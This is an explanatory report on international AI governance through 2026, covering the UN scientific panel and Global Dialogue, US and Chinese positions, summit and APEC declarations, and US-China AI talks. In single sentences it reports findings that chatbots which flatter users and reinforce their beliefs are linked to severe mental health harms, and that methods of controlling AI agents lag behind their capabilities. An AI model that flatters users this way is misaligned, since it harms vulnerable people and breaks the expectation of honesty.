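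The Assembly appointed the members on 12 February 2026, for terms ending on 11 February 2029. Routine appointments usually pass without a vote, as those of two inspectors for another UN body, one of them American, had at the same meeting. But the United States requested a recorded vote on the panel. The appointments passed with 117 votes in favour, including China's, and 2 against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 member states did not vote.

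Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of the Russian expert, who it said had close links with Russian institutions, including helping to manage a leading state-owned bank. The EU welcomed the panel in a statement joined by Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea, so several of the United States' closest partners openly disagreed with it. Britain asked the panel's members to publish their rules for using evidence and settling disagreements, and China asked them to make capacity building a "core issue".

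### The preliminary report

On 1 July 2026 the panel released its first findings in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026). A comprehensive report is due in 2027. The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

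The panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lag behind. It also documented links between severe mental health harms and chatbots that flatter users and reinforce their existing beliefs. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026) summarizes these findings. The report describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may be too late if they wait until it is clear.

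The panel also measured how concentrated AI is. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 per cent. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues had published the same shares in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) and estimated that their data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the two countries' lead is so large that better data would probably still show them ahead of all others.

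In Geneva, Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the panel, presented its findings on governance. He said that governments measure money, computing power and what AI models can do, but have few ways of telling whether their rules work. The panel also lacked evidence from poorer countries. This is a serious gap in a report for all 193 UN member states, because a safeguard studied only in English, or only in rich countries, may fail elsewhere.

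Bengio and Ressa declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. Even so, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three co-authors argued in Tech Policy Press on 8 July that the preliminary report did not establish the panel's independence. Song illustrated their concern when he cited his own country's work with the UN as a model of help for developing countries. His remark does not show that a government influenced the findings, but published working rules of the kind Britain requested would make such influence easier to detect.

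### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue's task is to discuss AI governance and share experience. Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes meetings of up to two days a year, alongside other UN events in Geneva or New York. Resolution 79/325 lists seven subjects:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- gaps in countries' capacity
- social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects
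- whether different countries' rules can work together
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

The Dialogue covers only civilian AI. In his opening speech, Guterres again called for a ban on autonomous weapons that kill without human control, but governments negotiate on those weapons elsewhere.

More than 1,500 written submissions arrived during six months of consultations. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity building first, while most of the other groups, which included companies, researchers and civil society, put safety first. Many governments already wanted help with electricity, data centres and training more than they wanted rules for frontier models that their own companies do not build. China therefore did not have to persuade most governments to favour capacity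 building, its main theme.

The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres told the opening ceremony that 193 nations were stepping through the door together, but the official count was 163 delegations. The more than 3,000 participants included over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The presidents of Estonia, Georgia and Iceland spoke, as did the prime ministers of Luxembourg and Eswatini.

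China sent a minister, Li Lecheng, who heads the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The United States took part at working level. Its speaker, Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's White House science office, emphasised economic growth, wider use of AI and the protection of liberty. The United States had called the forum's creation an overreach, and the rank of its representative signalled how little it expected from the forum.

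Li proposed equal rights to develop AI, cooperation on open-source models, and global standards based on broad consensus. Zambia, speaking earlier for the Group of Friends, had repeated much of Xi's 2023 Initiative, including the equal right to develop AI and suppliers' duty to obey the laws of the countries where people use their products. It also urged states not to impose unilateral economic measures that violate international law. On safety, the group went further than the Initiative by proposing that countries share risk-assessment tools and safety-test data.

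Speakers from smaller countries were often more specific. Cambodia wanted governments to share information on AI incidents so that all could learn from one country's failures. Indonesia's minister summed up her position as "capacity before compliance", meaning that poorer states should not have to meet standards before they have the means to do so. Malawi's minister said that countries like his lack scale but are held to the same high standards, so they must either take unacceptable risks or be left behind.

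### What came out of Geneva

The session ended without a joint declaration. Its formal product is a summary by the co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. They wrote it themselves, so it commits no government. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the four points on which they saw views converging:

- AI can help development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
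- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still decide which countries benefit.
- Human rights, and children's safety in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

These points are so broad that few delegations would dispute them, and the co-chairs' list contains no test, deadline or limit for frontier models.

The co-chairs also set up an AI Partnership Hub, a voluntary platform on which governments and organisations present projects that others may join. UN agencies launched an improved catalogue of their own work. According to speakers in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, it lists 623 capacity-building initiatives across 66 UN bodies, but only 87 involve more than one body. A small ministry can now find these offers in one place, but it must still choose among hundreds of them.

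At the meeting, Guterres asked companies to sign a child safety pledge that would commit them to testing any AI system children can access and to accepting independent oversight. He also announced that more than 20 states had nominated centres for a capacity-building network, and that he would soon recommend a global fund for skills, data and affordable computing power. According to the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told reporters that the fund would exist by the next Dialogue but that she could not yet give an amount. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to raise the money.

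The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with the ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis as co-chairs. The UN describes the Dialogue as annual, but participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that the Assembly has so far mandated only this one further session. Without a new decision, the panel would continue until 2029 but would no longer have a meeting to receive its reports.

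### The American case

American officials' first objection is that AI is not the UN's business. In the February debate, the US representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She urged the organisation to return to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. But the UN Charter also tasks the organisation with promoting cooperation on economic and social problems, and the United States itself brought AI before the Assembly in March 2024.

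Another objection is to central control of AI, which Kratsios rejected before the Security Council in September 2025. Five months later, he told a summit in New Delhi that AI could not improve people's lives if bureaucracies controlled it (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In the same speech, he complained that the UN Dialogue and similar forums "maintain a general atmosphere of fear" (White House, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

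"Control" is the wrong word for what the two bodies do. The panel is not allowed to recommend policy. The Dialogue cannot license a model, inspect a data centre or fine a developer, and the Assembly, which created both bodies, cannot give orders to an American company. Kratsios's complaint about fear is partly fair, since Guterres warned in Geneva of an experiment on whole societies without their consent. But Guterres also said that AI could compress decades of development into years if used well and shared widely.

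The American worry makes more sense as a prediction. Guterres wants "common baselines for frontier systems". Luxembourg's prime minister said that governments should be ready to adopt binding international rules where voluntary principles fall short, and Eswatini's prime minister asked for rules that authorities can enforce across borders. Under the 2025 resolution, the co-chairs' summary and the panel's report will be the basis for "common understandings" among member states in 2027. Those would not be binding either, but governments could copy them into national laws, and American companies selling products in those countries would have to follow them. A treaty could follow, but the United States would be bound only if it joined.

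The US representative also spoke of technologies that will "determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century". The United States has about three quarters of the largest known AI computing capacity, so it has little reason to let an assembly in which it has one vote of 193 discuss how others should share it. Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg was less absolute in June 2026. He called the White House "highly skeptical" of supranational bodies but saw benefits in working with partners on some security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). The administration therefore objects mainly to universal bodies and is open to cooperating with governments it chooses.

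### The Chinese case

China calls the UN the main channel for governing AI because every state belongs to it. At the launch of the Dialogue in September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called for "equal participation, equal decision-making and equal benefits" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting*, 2025). In Geneva, Ambassador Jia Guide said that digital sovereignty includes the right to choose AI products without pressure to take sides. He was speaking to governments that buy from both Chinese and American companies and want to keep doing so.

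The argument about participation is strong, because the 163 delegations in Geneva must have included dozens from the 118 countries that the UN had found outside every major AI initiative in 2024. The Dialogue has not given states an equal say in decisions, because it has so far taken none on AI. It also cannot deliver equal benefits, which depend on money and chips that its members would have to supply.

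China gives up almost nothing by supporting such a forum. The UN bodies cannot inspect DeepSeek or delay the release of a Chinese model, and they do not cover China's military use of AI. China gains a large audience for its complaints about American restrictions, though the Dialogue has no power to lift them. The UN bodies' lack of power undermines the American warning about global control. It also makes China's support for the UN weak evidence of whether it would accept outside limits on its own developers.

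China also presents itself as the advocate of countries that AI has left behind, but on the evidence it is one of the leaders. Saudi Arabia's communications minister complained in Geneva that two countries hold 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and intellectual property. He did not name them, but the panel's figures for the American and Chinese shares of computing power also add up to 90 per cent.

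## AI summits and regional groups: what the United States and China signed

Since 2023, governments have also agreed on AI texts outside the UN. Some come from the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England, and others from the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) conferences, which the Netherlands and South Korea started. The rest come from standing groups such as the G20 and the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC).

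The table covers fifteen of these texts, none of them legally binding. "Endorsed" means a country is on the published list of supporters. "Accepted" means it joined a consensus of the whole group, for which there is no such list.

| Text | Date | Main commitment | United States | China | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague | 16 February 2023 | Use military AI responsibly | Endorsed | Endorsed | Expert commission, which reported in 2025 |
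| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | Identify and study the risks of frontier AI together | Endorsed | Endorsed | International AI Safety Report |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | Work towards thresholds for severe AI risks | Endorsed | Did not endorse | No thresholds at the next summit |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | 10 September 2024 | Keep humans responsible for military AI; assess its risks | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Third conference, in Spain |
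| G20 declaration, Rio de Janeiro | 18 November 2024 | Use AI for development; uphold the G20's 2019 AI principles | Accepted | Accepted | G20 task force on AI in 2025 |
| Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | 11 February 2025 | Make AI open, inclusive and sustainable | Did not endorse | Endorsed | Next summit, in New Delhi |
| BRICS statement on AI governance, Rio de Janeiro | 6 July 2025 | Put the UN at the centre of AI governance | Not a member | Accepted | No reporting duty |
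| Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) declaration, Tianjin | 1 September 2025 | Respect every country's equal right to develop and use AI | Not a member | Accepted | Roadmap agreed that June |
| APEC AI Initiative, Gyeongju | 1 November 2025 | Use AI for growth; build skills and infrastructure | Accepted | Accepted | Forum in Chengdu |
| G20 declaration, Johannesburg | 22 November 2025 | Widen access to AI, especially in Africa | Boycotted the summit | Accepted | AI for Africa initiative |
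| REAIM document, A Coruña | 5 February 2026 | Keep humans responsible for AI weapons; clear chains of command | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Left to each government |
| New Delhi Declaration | 21 February 2026 | Spread the benefits of AI through voluntary cooperation | Endorsed | Endorsed | Summit in Geneva in 2027 |
| APEC forum statement, Chengdu | 24 July 2026 | Cooperate on security, adoption, innovation and access | Accepted | Accepted | AI policy dialogue |
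| APEC Shenzhen Outlook | 19 November 2026 | Adopt "digital and emerging technologies" across the economy | Accepted | Accepted | Separate statement on jobs |
| APEC statement on employment, Shenzhen | 19 November 2026 | Use the same technologies to create jobs and train workers | Accepted | Accepted | Annual progress report |

Both powers supported eight of the fifteen. China alone supported four, though the United States could not have joined two of those because it does not belong to BRICS or the SCO. The United States alone supported two, both in 2024.

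### Endorsement and consensus

At the AI summits and the REAIM conferences, the host country drafts a text, negotiates it with the other governments and publishes the names of those that endorse it. A government that dislikes the text can decline to endorse it but cannot stop others from doing so, so its absence from the list is fairly good evidence of what it thinks of the text.

APEC, BRICS and the SCO issue their declarations in the name of all their members, and the G20 normally does too. Officials exchange drafts for months. If one member objects to a sentence, the chair looks for wording that every member can accept or removes it. Sometimes this fails. In 2018, APEC's leaders ended their meeting without a declaration for the first time because the United States and China could not agree on a passage about trade.

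A promise must specify who will do what, and preferably by when, before outsiders can check whether a government has kept it. Each of these details gives some member a reason to object, so negotiators tend to remove them. The Chengdu statement is typical. Its Chinese version (APEC, 2026) uses the verb for "encourage" seven times, for example to encourage members to consider AI policies that balance risk and responsible use. A government could comply with that sentence by considering such a policy and then rejecting it. The statement's one firm plan is to hold an AI policy dialogue alongside a meeting of the group's digital economy officials.

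A text that governments endorse one by one can be more demanding, but the countries that matter most may decline to endorse it. In A Coruña, 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the document on military AI, which called for risk assessments, testing, training and clear chains of command. Britain, France, Germany and South Korea supported it, but the United States and China, which have the most advanced military AI, did not.

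### How the two powers changed places

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union supported the Bletchley Declaration. It covered catastrophic risks from frontier models, including misuse in cyberattacks and biotechnology, and the risk that people could lose control of the models. Britain had insisted on inviting China despite criticism at home. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, and endorsed the text alongside the United States. Both countries had endorsed the first REAIM text nine months earlier.

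At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the United States endorsed two statements that China did not. In the first, the leaders of the G7, the EU, South Korea, Singapore and Australia committed to protecting democratic values. The second came from the ministers' session the next day, the only one China took part in. In it, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds, the points at which a model's abilities would pose severe risks unless its developer added safeguards. One of their examples was a model that could help terrorists make chemical or biological weapons. In September, China also declined to endorse the REAIM blueprint, which the United States supported.

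In Paris in February 2025, China signed the summit statement and the United States refused, reversing their positions at the Seoul summit nine months earlier. The statement had about 60 signatories, including France and India. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". Britain also refused to sign, saying that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security.

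The change of president in Washington explains much of this. Under Biden, the United States supported every text in the table from 2023 and 2024. Under Trump, it did not endorse the Paris statement, the Johannesburg declaration or the A Coruña document. But the summits had also changed. Britain held a "safety" summit, France an "action" summit and India an "impact" summit. The Paris text was mostly about access, jobs and energy use, and contained none of the thresholds promised in Seoul. This made it much closer to China's position than the Seoul statement, so the two lists are not evidence that China had come to accept limits on frontier AI just as the United States abandoned them.

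A year later, the United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, even though Kratsios had rejected global governance of AI at the same summit. The declaration created no regulator and described its projects as voluntary, so the administration could support it without contradicting him. China had no reason to object to a text about spreading the benefits of AI. Initially, 88 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration.

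At the REAIM summits on military AI, the United States and China both endorsed the outcome document in 2023, only one of them did in 2024, and neither did in A Coruña in 2026. There, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the difficulty as a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits, but each fears that accepting them would make it fall behind its rivals. The United States and China have since discussed human control of military AI with each other outside REAIM.

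### BRICS, the SCO and the G20

China's preferred language is easiest to find in statements by groups the United States does not belong to. The BRICS statement of July 2025 calls for UN-centred global governance and respect for national sovereignty. The SCO declaration, adopted in Tianjin two months later, repeats the principle from Xi's 2023 Initiative that countries have an equal right to develop and use AI. India, a member of both groups, and Brazil, a member of BRICS, have also worked with the United States on AI, so membership does not mean siding with China.

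The United States and China have to negotiate with each other in the G20. In 2019 both accepted the group's AI principles, which drew on those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly rich countries. They reaffirmed the principles in Rio in 2024. Consensus broke down at the Johannesburg summit in 2025. The United States boycotted the meeting and objected to any declaration issued without its agreement, but South Africa published one with the support of most other members, including China. The declaration promised to help African countries obtain computing power, data and training.

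The United States holds the G20 presidency in 2026 and is due to host the leaders' summit in Miami in December. It has said it wants to focus on growth, energy and new technology.

### APEC before Shenzhen

APEC has 21 members, which it calls economies because Hong Kong and Taiwan take part. They include the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea, and together they produce more than half of the world's output.

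The AI Initiative that APEC adopted in South Korea treats AI mainly as a source of productivity and growth (APEC, 2025). Trump left before the leaders met, and Bessent took his place. The leaders' main declaration omitted multilateralism and the World Trade Organization (WTO), both of which the previous year's declaration had mentioned. Analysts quoted by GDN Online saw the omission as a sign of US influence.

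The statement from the July 2026 Chengdu forum is more detailed. It supports "safety first" development, cross-border data flows, and open-source models with strong safeguards, and it praises market-oriented policies. Both governments could find something they wanted in it, as in the 2024 UN resolutions.

### What the leaders adopted in Shenzhen

Xi chaired the APEC leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November 2026. The main text, the Shenzhen Outlook, reaffirmed that APEC works by "voluntary, non-binding and consensus-building principles" (APEC, 2026). Its chapter on innovation covers infrastructure, skills, public services and small businesses, and encourages members to address data breaches, online scams and the malicious use of technology. It does not mention testing powerful models or keeping them under human control.

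The same chapter mentions AI only once, in the title of the 2025 Initiative. Everywhere else the leaders wrote "digital and emerging technologies". The separate statement on employment uses that phrase 14 times in six paragraphs, sometimes very awkwardly, as in "foundational digital and emerging technologies knowledge" (APEC, 2026). The sentence would read naturally with "AI" instead, which suggests that the negotiators replaced the word late in the drafting. The most likely reason is that the two governments no longer used the same word for AI. The Chengdu statement had used "AI" freely in July, before Washington adopted "superintelligence".

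The employment statement says members will protect workers' rights, retrain people whose jobs change, and use technology to match job seekers with vacancies. It is also clearer than the Outlook about what happens next. A working group on human resources will continue the work, and senior officials will cover progress in an annual report. But the statement sets no deadline and no target for how many workers to train.

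### What Xi proposed

In *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, Xi (2026) told the other leaders that innovation was one of four "pillars" of an Asia-Pacific community and called the digital economy and AI "the engines of innovation-driven growth". He proposed better digital infrastructure, regional cooperation on data, secure cross-border data flows, and broad use of AI in industry. He also wanted an "open, fair, just and nondiscriminatory environment" for cooperation in science and technology, wording that closely resembles China's 2024 resolution at the UN.

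Xi did not mention American chip controls in that passage, and he had been just as careful when he spoke to business executives the day before. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said China wanted to appear as a partner in technology, in contrast to the more restrictive United States (Kurtenbach and Castillo, 2026, *China's Xi and other Asian leaders say Asia-Pacific must embrace open trade*). Xi could make that contrast without naming the United States, which had just tightened its chip rules again.

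Xi also promised $20 million for APEC cooperation on AI and other areas. The whole sum would buy only several hundred H200 AI chips. According to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), China will also set up institutions that work on digital technology, data flows, clean energy and small businesses.

China hosted the summit but could not override American objections, and the leaders did not adopt all of Xi's language. He called for an "open ecosystem for innovation", while the Outlook supports a "competitive, resilient and secure innovation ecosystem". *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit* (Xi, 2026, published by Xinhua) defended a trading system centred on the WTO, but the Outlook's trade chapter does not name the WTO. The closest the Outlook comes to China's complaint about export controls is a sentence in the connectivity chapter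 about the "transparency of measures that may affect trade or disrupt supply chains". That description fits both American chip controls and China's controls on rare earths.

Xi also did not ask the group for safety rules in his passage on AI. He raised AI safety separately with Trump, urging the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese account cited in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

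### What Trump said

Trump opened his remarks with AI, which he called superintelligence. He said it was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that governments had to manage very carefully. He also called it the greatest technological change since the industrial revolution and said he was proud that the United States led the world in it, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı*.

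Accounts of his most important sentence differ. IANS, which relied on White House press pool reports, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation" and anything that would "control and stifle SI". Anadolu and *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) have "globalist" instead of "robust". The difference matters because opposition to robust regulation would extend to strict American laws, whereas opposition to globalist regulation concerns only rules from abroad. "Globalist" is more likely to be right, because two news agencies reported it and it matches what Kratsios had been saying for more than a year.

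Trump added that the United States would not allow such regulation to happen. He could easily keep that promise in APEC, which works by consensus and has no power to regulate. IANS noted that he announced no new order, bill or repeal. His government also accepted the Outlook, which supports "responsible approaches" to technology. That phrase does not contradict his promise, because it leaves each government to decide what is responsible.

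### Commitments that led to action

The clearest result of the Bletchley Declaration is the International AI Safety Report. The governments at Bletchley supported a shared review of the science, and Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN's panel, led about 100 experts in writing it. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The United States withheld its support from the second edition.

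On the second day at Bletchley, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with leading AI companies that government institutes should test new models before release. The British and American institutes then jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. They checked, among other things, how far the models could help with cyberattacks and biological research, and published their results. Of everything in the summit series, these tests come closest to a working safety measure, but they relied on the companies' consent.

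In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by the Paris summit explaining how they would measure severe risks and when they would stop developing or releasing a model. The deadline allowed outsiders to check whether they had kept the promise. By the spring of 2025, about a dozen companies had published frameworks, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon. Some of the dozen had joined later. Zhipu, the only Chinese company among the original 16, had not published one. The companies wrote their own thresholds and can change them.

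## US-China talks on AI, official and unofficial

American and Chinese officials are publicly known to have met for a dialogue on AI only twice, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. Otherwise, the two presidents have raised the subject at summits that also dealt with trade and regional conflicts. Scholars, researchers and former officials from the two countries have held unofficial talks since 2019, and their published proposals are more detailed than anything the governments have agreed to.

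### Geneva, May 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold the first official talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation to the talks in Geneva in May 2024. Yang Tao, who headed the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. It included officials from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the science and industry ministries and the state planning agency, some of whom write China's AI rules.

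American officials had told reporters in advance that they would not discuss joint research or negotiate over their technology controls. The two sides issued no joint statement, and each left the other's complaint out of its own account. The White House said afterwards that the delegations had compared their approaches to AI safety and risk management, and that the Americans had raised China's misuse of AI. China also called the talks constructive, but reported that its delegation had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry.

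Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met Wang Yi in Beijing that August. According to the Chinese account, they agreed to hold a second round at an appropriate time. It never took place, partly because Trump won the presidential election in early November and Biden left office in January. The agenda was also unpromising, because the Americans wanted to talk about dangerous uses of AI while China wanted relief from chip controls, which the Americans refused to discuss and tightened again in December 2024.

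Tariffs dominated US-China relations in the first months of Trump's second term. AI came up again when he met Xi in South Korea in October 2025. In China's account, Xi named AI as one of several fields in which the two countries could cooperate.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump told reporters after his state visit to Beijing that he and Xi had talked about AI safety. Asked what safeguards he meant, he replied "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Says He Discussed ‘Standard’ AI Safety Guardrails With Xi*. Gizmodo pointed out that no such standard exists. The United States has a patchwork of state AI laws, and China has its own rules.

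The summit produced no signed text on AI, so The Next Web read Trump's remarks aboard Air Force One as a procedural signal that AI was now on the agenda, along with Nvidia's H200 chips. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) opened with the leaders' wish for "strategic stability", a phrase the two governments understand differently, and announced that Xi would visit Washington in the autumn.

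Experts disagreed about how much had changed. Fudan University (2026) argued that the meeting had helped move AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue" and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Specialists in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum run from Stanford University, were more cautious about the new consultation channels announced during the visit.

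On 21 July, Reuters revealed plans for a dialogue. According to Asia Times, the two main subjects were to be the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property. The second comes from an American complaint that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, wrongfully use material from American models to build cheaper products. The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026) had explained this complaint before the plans emerged. Chinese state media and commentators saw American interest in talks as a sign that Washington feared China was gaining the advantage.

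### New York, 20 September 2026

Bessent and Greer met He Lifeng at JPMorgan's headquarters on a Sunday, three days before Xi arrived in the United States. Caixin's *贝森特称美方提议建立中美AI安全通报机制 将提请峰会考虑* (2026) reports that the delegations entered by different side doors at about 10:30 a.m. and talked until almost 8 p.m., with a short midday break. Li Chenggang, the trade negotiator, and Liao Min, a vice minister of finance, accompanied He. Caixin did not name anyone from the CAC or the science and industry ministries, which had all sent officials to Geneva.

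The negotiators spent only part of the day on AI and also discussed reciprocal tariff cuts, the planned boards of trade and investment, and an extension of the trade truce. Afterwards Bessent described a "very successful engagement with the Chinese on trade and AI". *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit* (Mueller, 2026) reported that the two sides discussed setting up a formal AI dialogue. Bessent also announced his proposal for an alert system, which he said would go to the two presidents.

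China's first account was much shorter. The Commerce Ministry said only that the delegations had also held dialogues on AI-related issues, as quoted in China Daily's *China, US delegations hold trade talks in New York* (2026). On 24 September its spokesman, He Yadong, called them the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Several news reports shortened this to the first AI dialogue, which left out the earlier talks in Geneva. In a fuller version of his remarks in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, he named He Lifeng and Bessent as the dialogue's leaders. He did not mention the alert system, which Bessent had announced four days earlier.

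### Washington, 23 to 25 September 2026

On the morning of his summit with Xi, Trump posted that superintelligence would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added that this was China's position too and that the Justice Department was America's guardrail. A few hours later, Xi said beside him at the White House that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, concluded that the administration's public posture was not fully consistent with its private diplomacy.

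Trump's rejection of new rules can be reconciled with the dialogue that his government announced the next day, because the dialogue does not create any. Its stated purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits. Neither side's description of the dialogue mentions intellectual property, which had been expected near the top of the agenda.

Besides the dialogue, the leaders agreed to open a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts told the network that the working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear what kind of incident would be reported or what a notification would contain.

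### The American and Chinese accounts compared

The table compares what each side published about AI after the three meetings in autumn 2026. For New York and Shenzhen, the American accounts are remarks by Trump, Bessent and Greer.

| Meeting | In both accounts | Only in American accounts | Only in Chinese accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 20 September | Officials discussed AI as well as trade | A proposed alert system; no discussion of chip controls in the AI talks | Description of the talks as the first AI dialogue under the economic and trade consultations |
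| Washington, 23–25 September | A dialogue on risks and benefits; an incident channel | An agreement to say "superintelligence"; next exchange "by" November | Next round "in" November |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | The presidents discussed AI | "Minimum guardrails"; human involvement in military decisions | Xi's call for coordination against security risks; Trump's call for more cooperation on superintelligence |

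The American and Chinese accounts match most closely for Washington. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) states the same purpose for the dialogue as the White House did and also reports the incident channel, so officials had probably agreed on that language beforehand. In New York and Shenzhen, where the two governments spoke without an agreed text, the American side reported specific measures while the Chinese side reported only general aims.

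China does not appear to have adopted "super intelligence", Trump's term for AI. In its English account of the Shenzhen meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xinhua uses "artificial intelligence" when reporting Xi's remarks and "super intelligence" when reporting Trump's. Its editors evidently treat "super intelligence" as Trump's own term.

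### Shenzhen and the "minimum guardrails"

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug. George Chen of The Asia Group told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both governments might prefer to start with something that would show results.

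The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from Trump's NBC interview, in which he also said that he and Xi had not defined it. According to BigGo Finance, he said that both leaders had a strong interest in the subject and added, "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails". BigGo Finance also wrote that the two leaders had agreed to establish such guardrails, but the quote only expresses an opinion that they would be useful.

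Even the wording of Trump's remarks is uncertain. BigGo Finance converts its dollar figures into yen, which suggests that it worked from a Japanese report, and its version of his APEC speech differs from the English quotations in other outlets. It quotes him as opposing rules that "control and suppress" superintelligence, where IANS has "control and stifle". The NBC quotation may also have been translated into Japanese and back into English. The quotations probably convey Trump's general meaning, but their exact wording is not reliable enough to support an argument.

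Xinhua's account of the meeting has no equivalent phrase, though it reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. It also omits the pledge on military decisions, which Bessent called one of the main achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne.

### Did the November round take place?

Public accounts of the Shenzhen meeting do not show that the promised round of the AI dialogue took place as a separate meeting. Xinhua did not mention one, and neither did Bessent when he listed the results of the trip, although he leads the dialogue for the United States. No list of participants, agenda or result has been published.

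The two governments may have meant different things by the promise. The White House had promised an "exchange", which could include a conversation between the presidents. In September, the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took the word to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. Xinhua's word, "round", sounds more like a meeting of officials.

Officials met by video on 13 November, but for the first session of the Board of Trade, which deals with tariffs on non-sensitive goods. Bessent and He may also have discussed AI privately in November, but if so, they have not said publicly what they covered. The two presidents' hour-long conversation, much of it about trade, energy and Taiwan, could not have replaced the comparison of testing methods that Bessent had predicted on 10 November. The presidents' next chance to set a date is the G20 summit in Miami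 in mid-December.

### How unofficial talks work

In diplomacy, Track 1 meetings are between governments, and Track 2 meetings are between private citizens, such as scholars and retired officials. In Track 1.5 meetings, serving officials join the private participants, usually in a personal capacity. Two institutions, one from each country, usually act as hosts. They choose the participants, agree on an agenda and bar participants from quoting one another. Participants then brief officials at home, and sometimes the group publishes a paper.

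Unofficial talks let people test an idea without committing their governments to it. A retired general can ask how China would react to a limit on a certain weapon, and no government loses face if the answer is hostile. Unofficial talks can also continue when official ones stop, as they did after Geneva.

In the unofficial talks, the Chinese delegation is closer to its government than the American one. American participants mostly work for private universities, think tanks and companies, and many criticise their government in public. Most Chinese participants work for state universities or institutes and have less freedom to depart from official policy. Their statements may therefore be less original, but they are often a better guide to what their government would accept.

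The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva twice in 2023, months before the US and Chinese governments held their own talks there.

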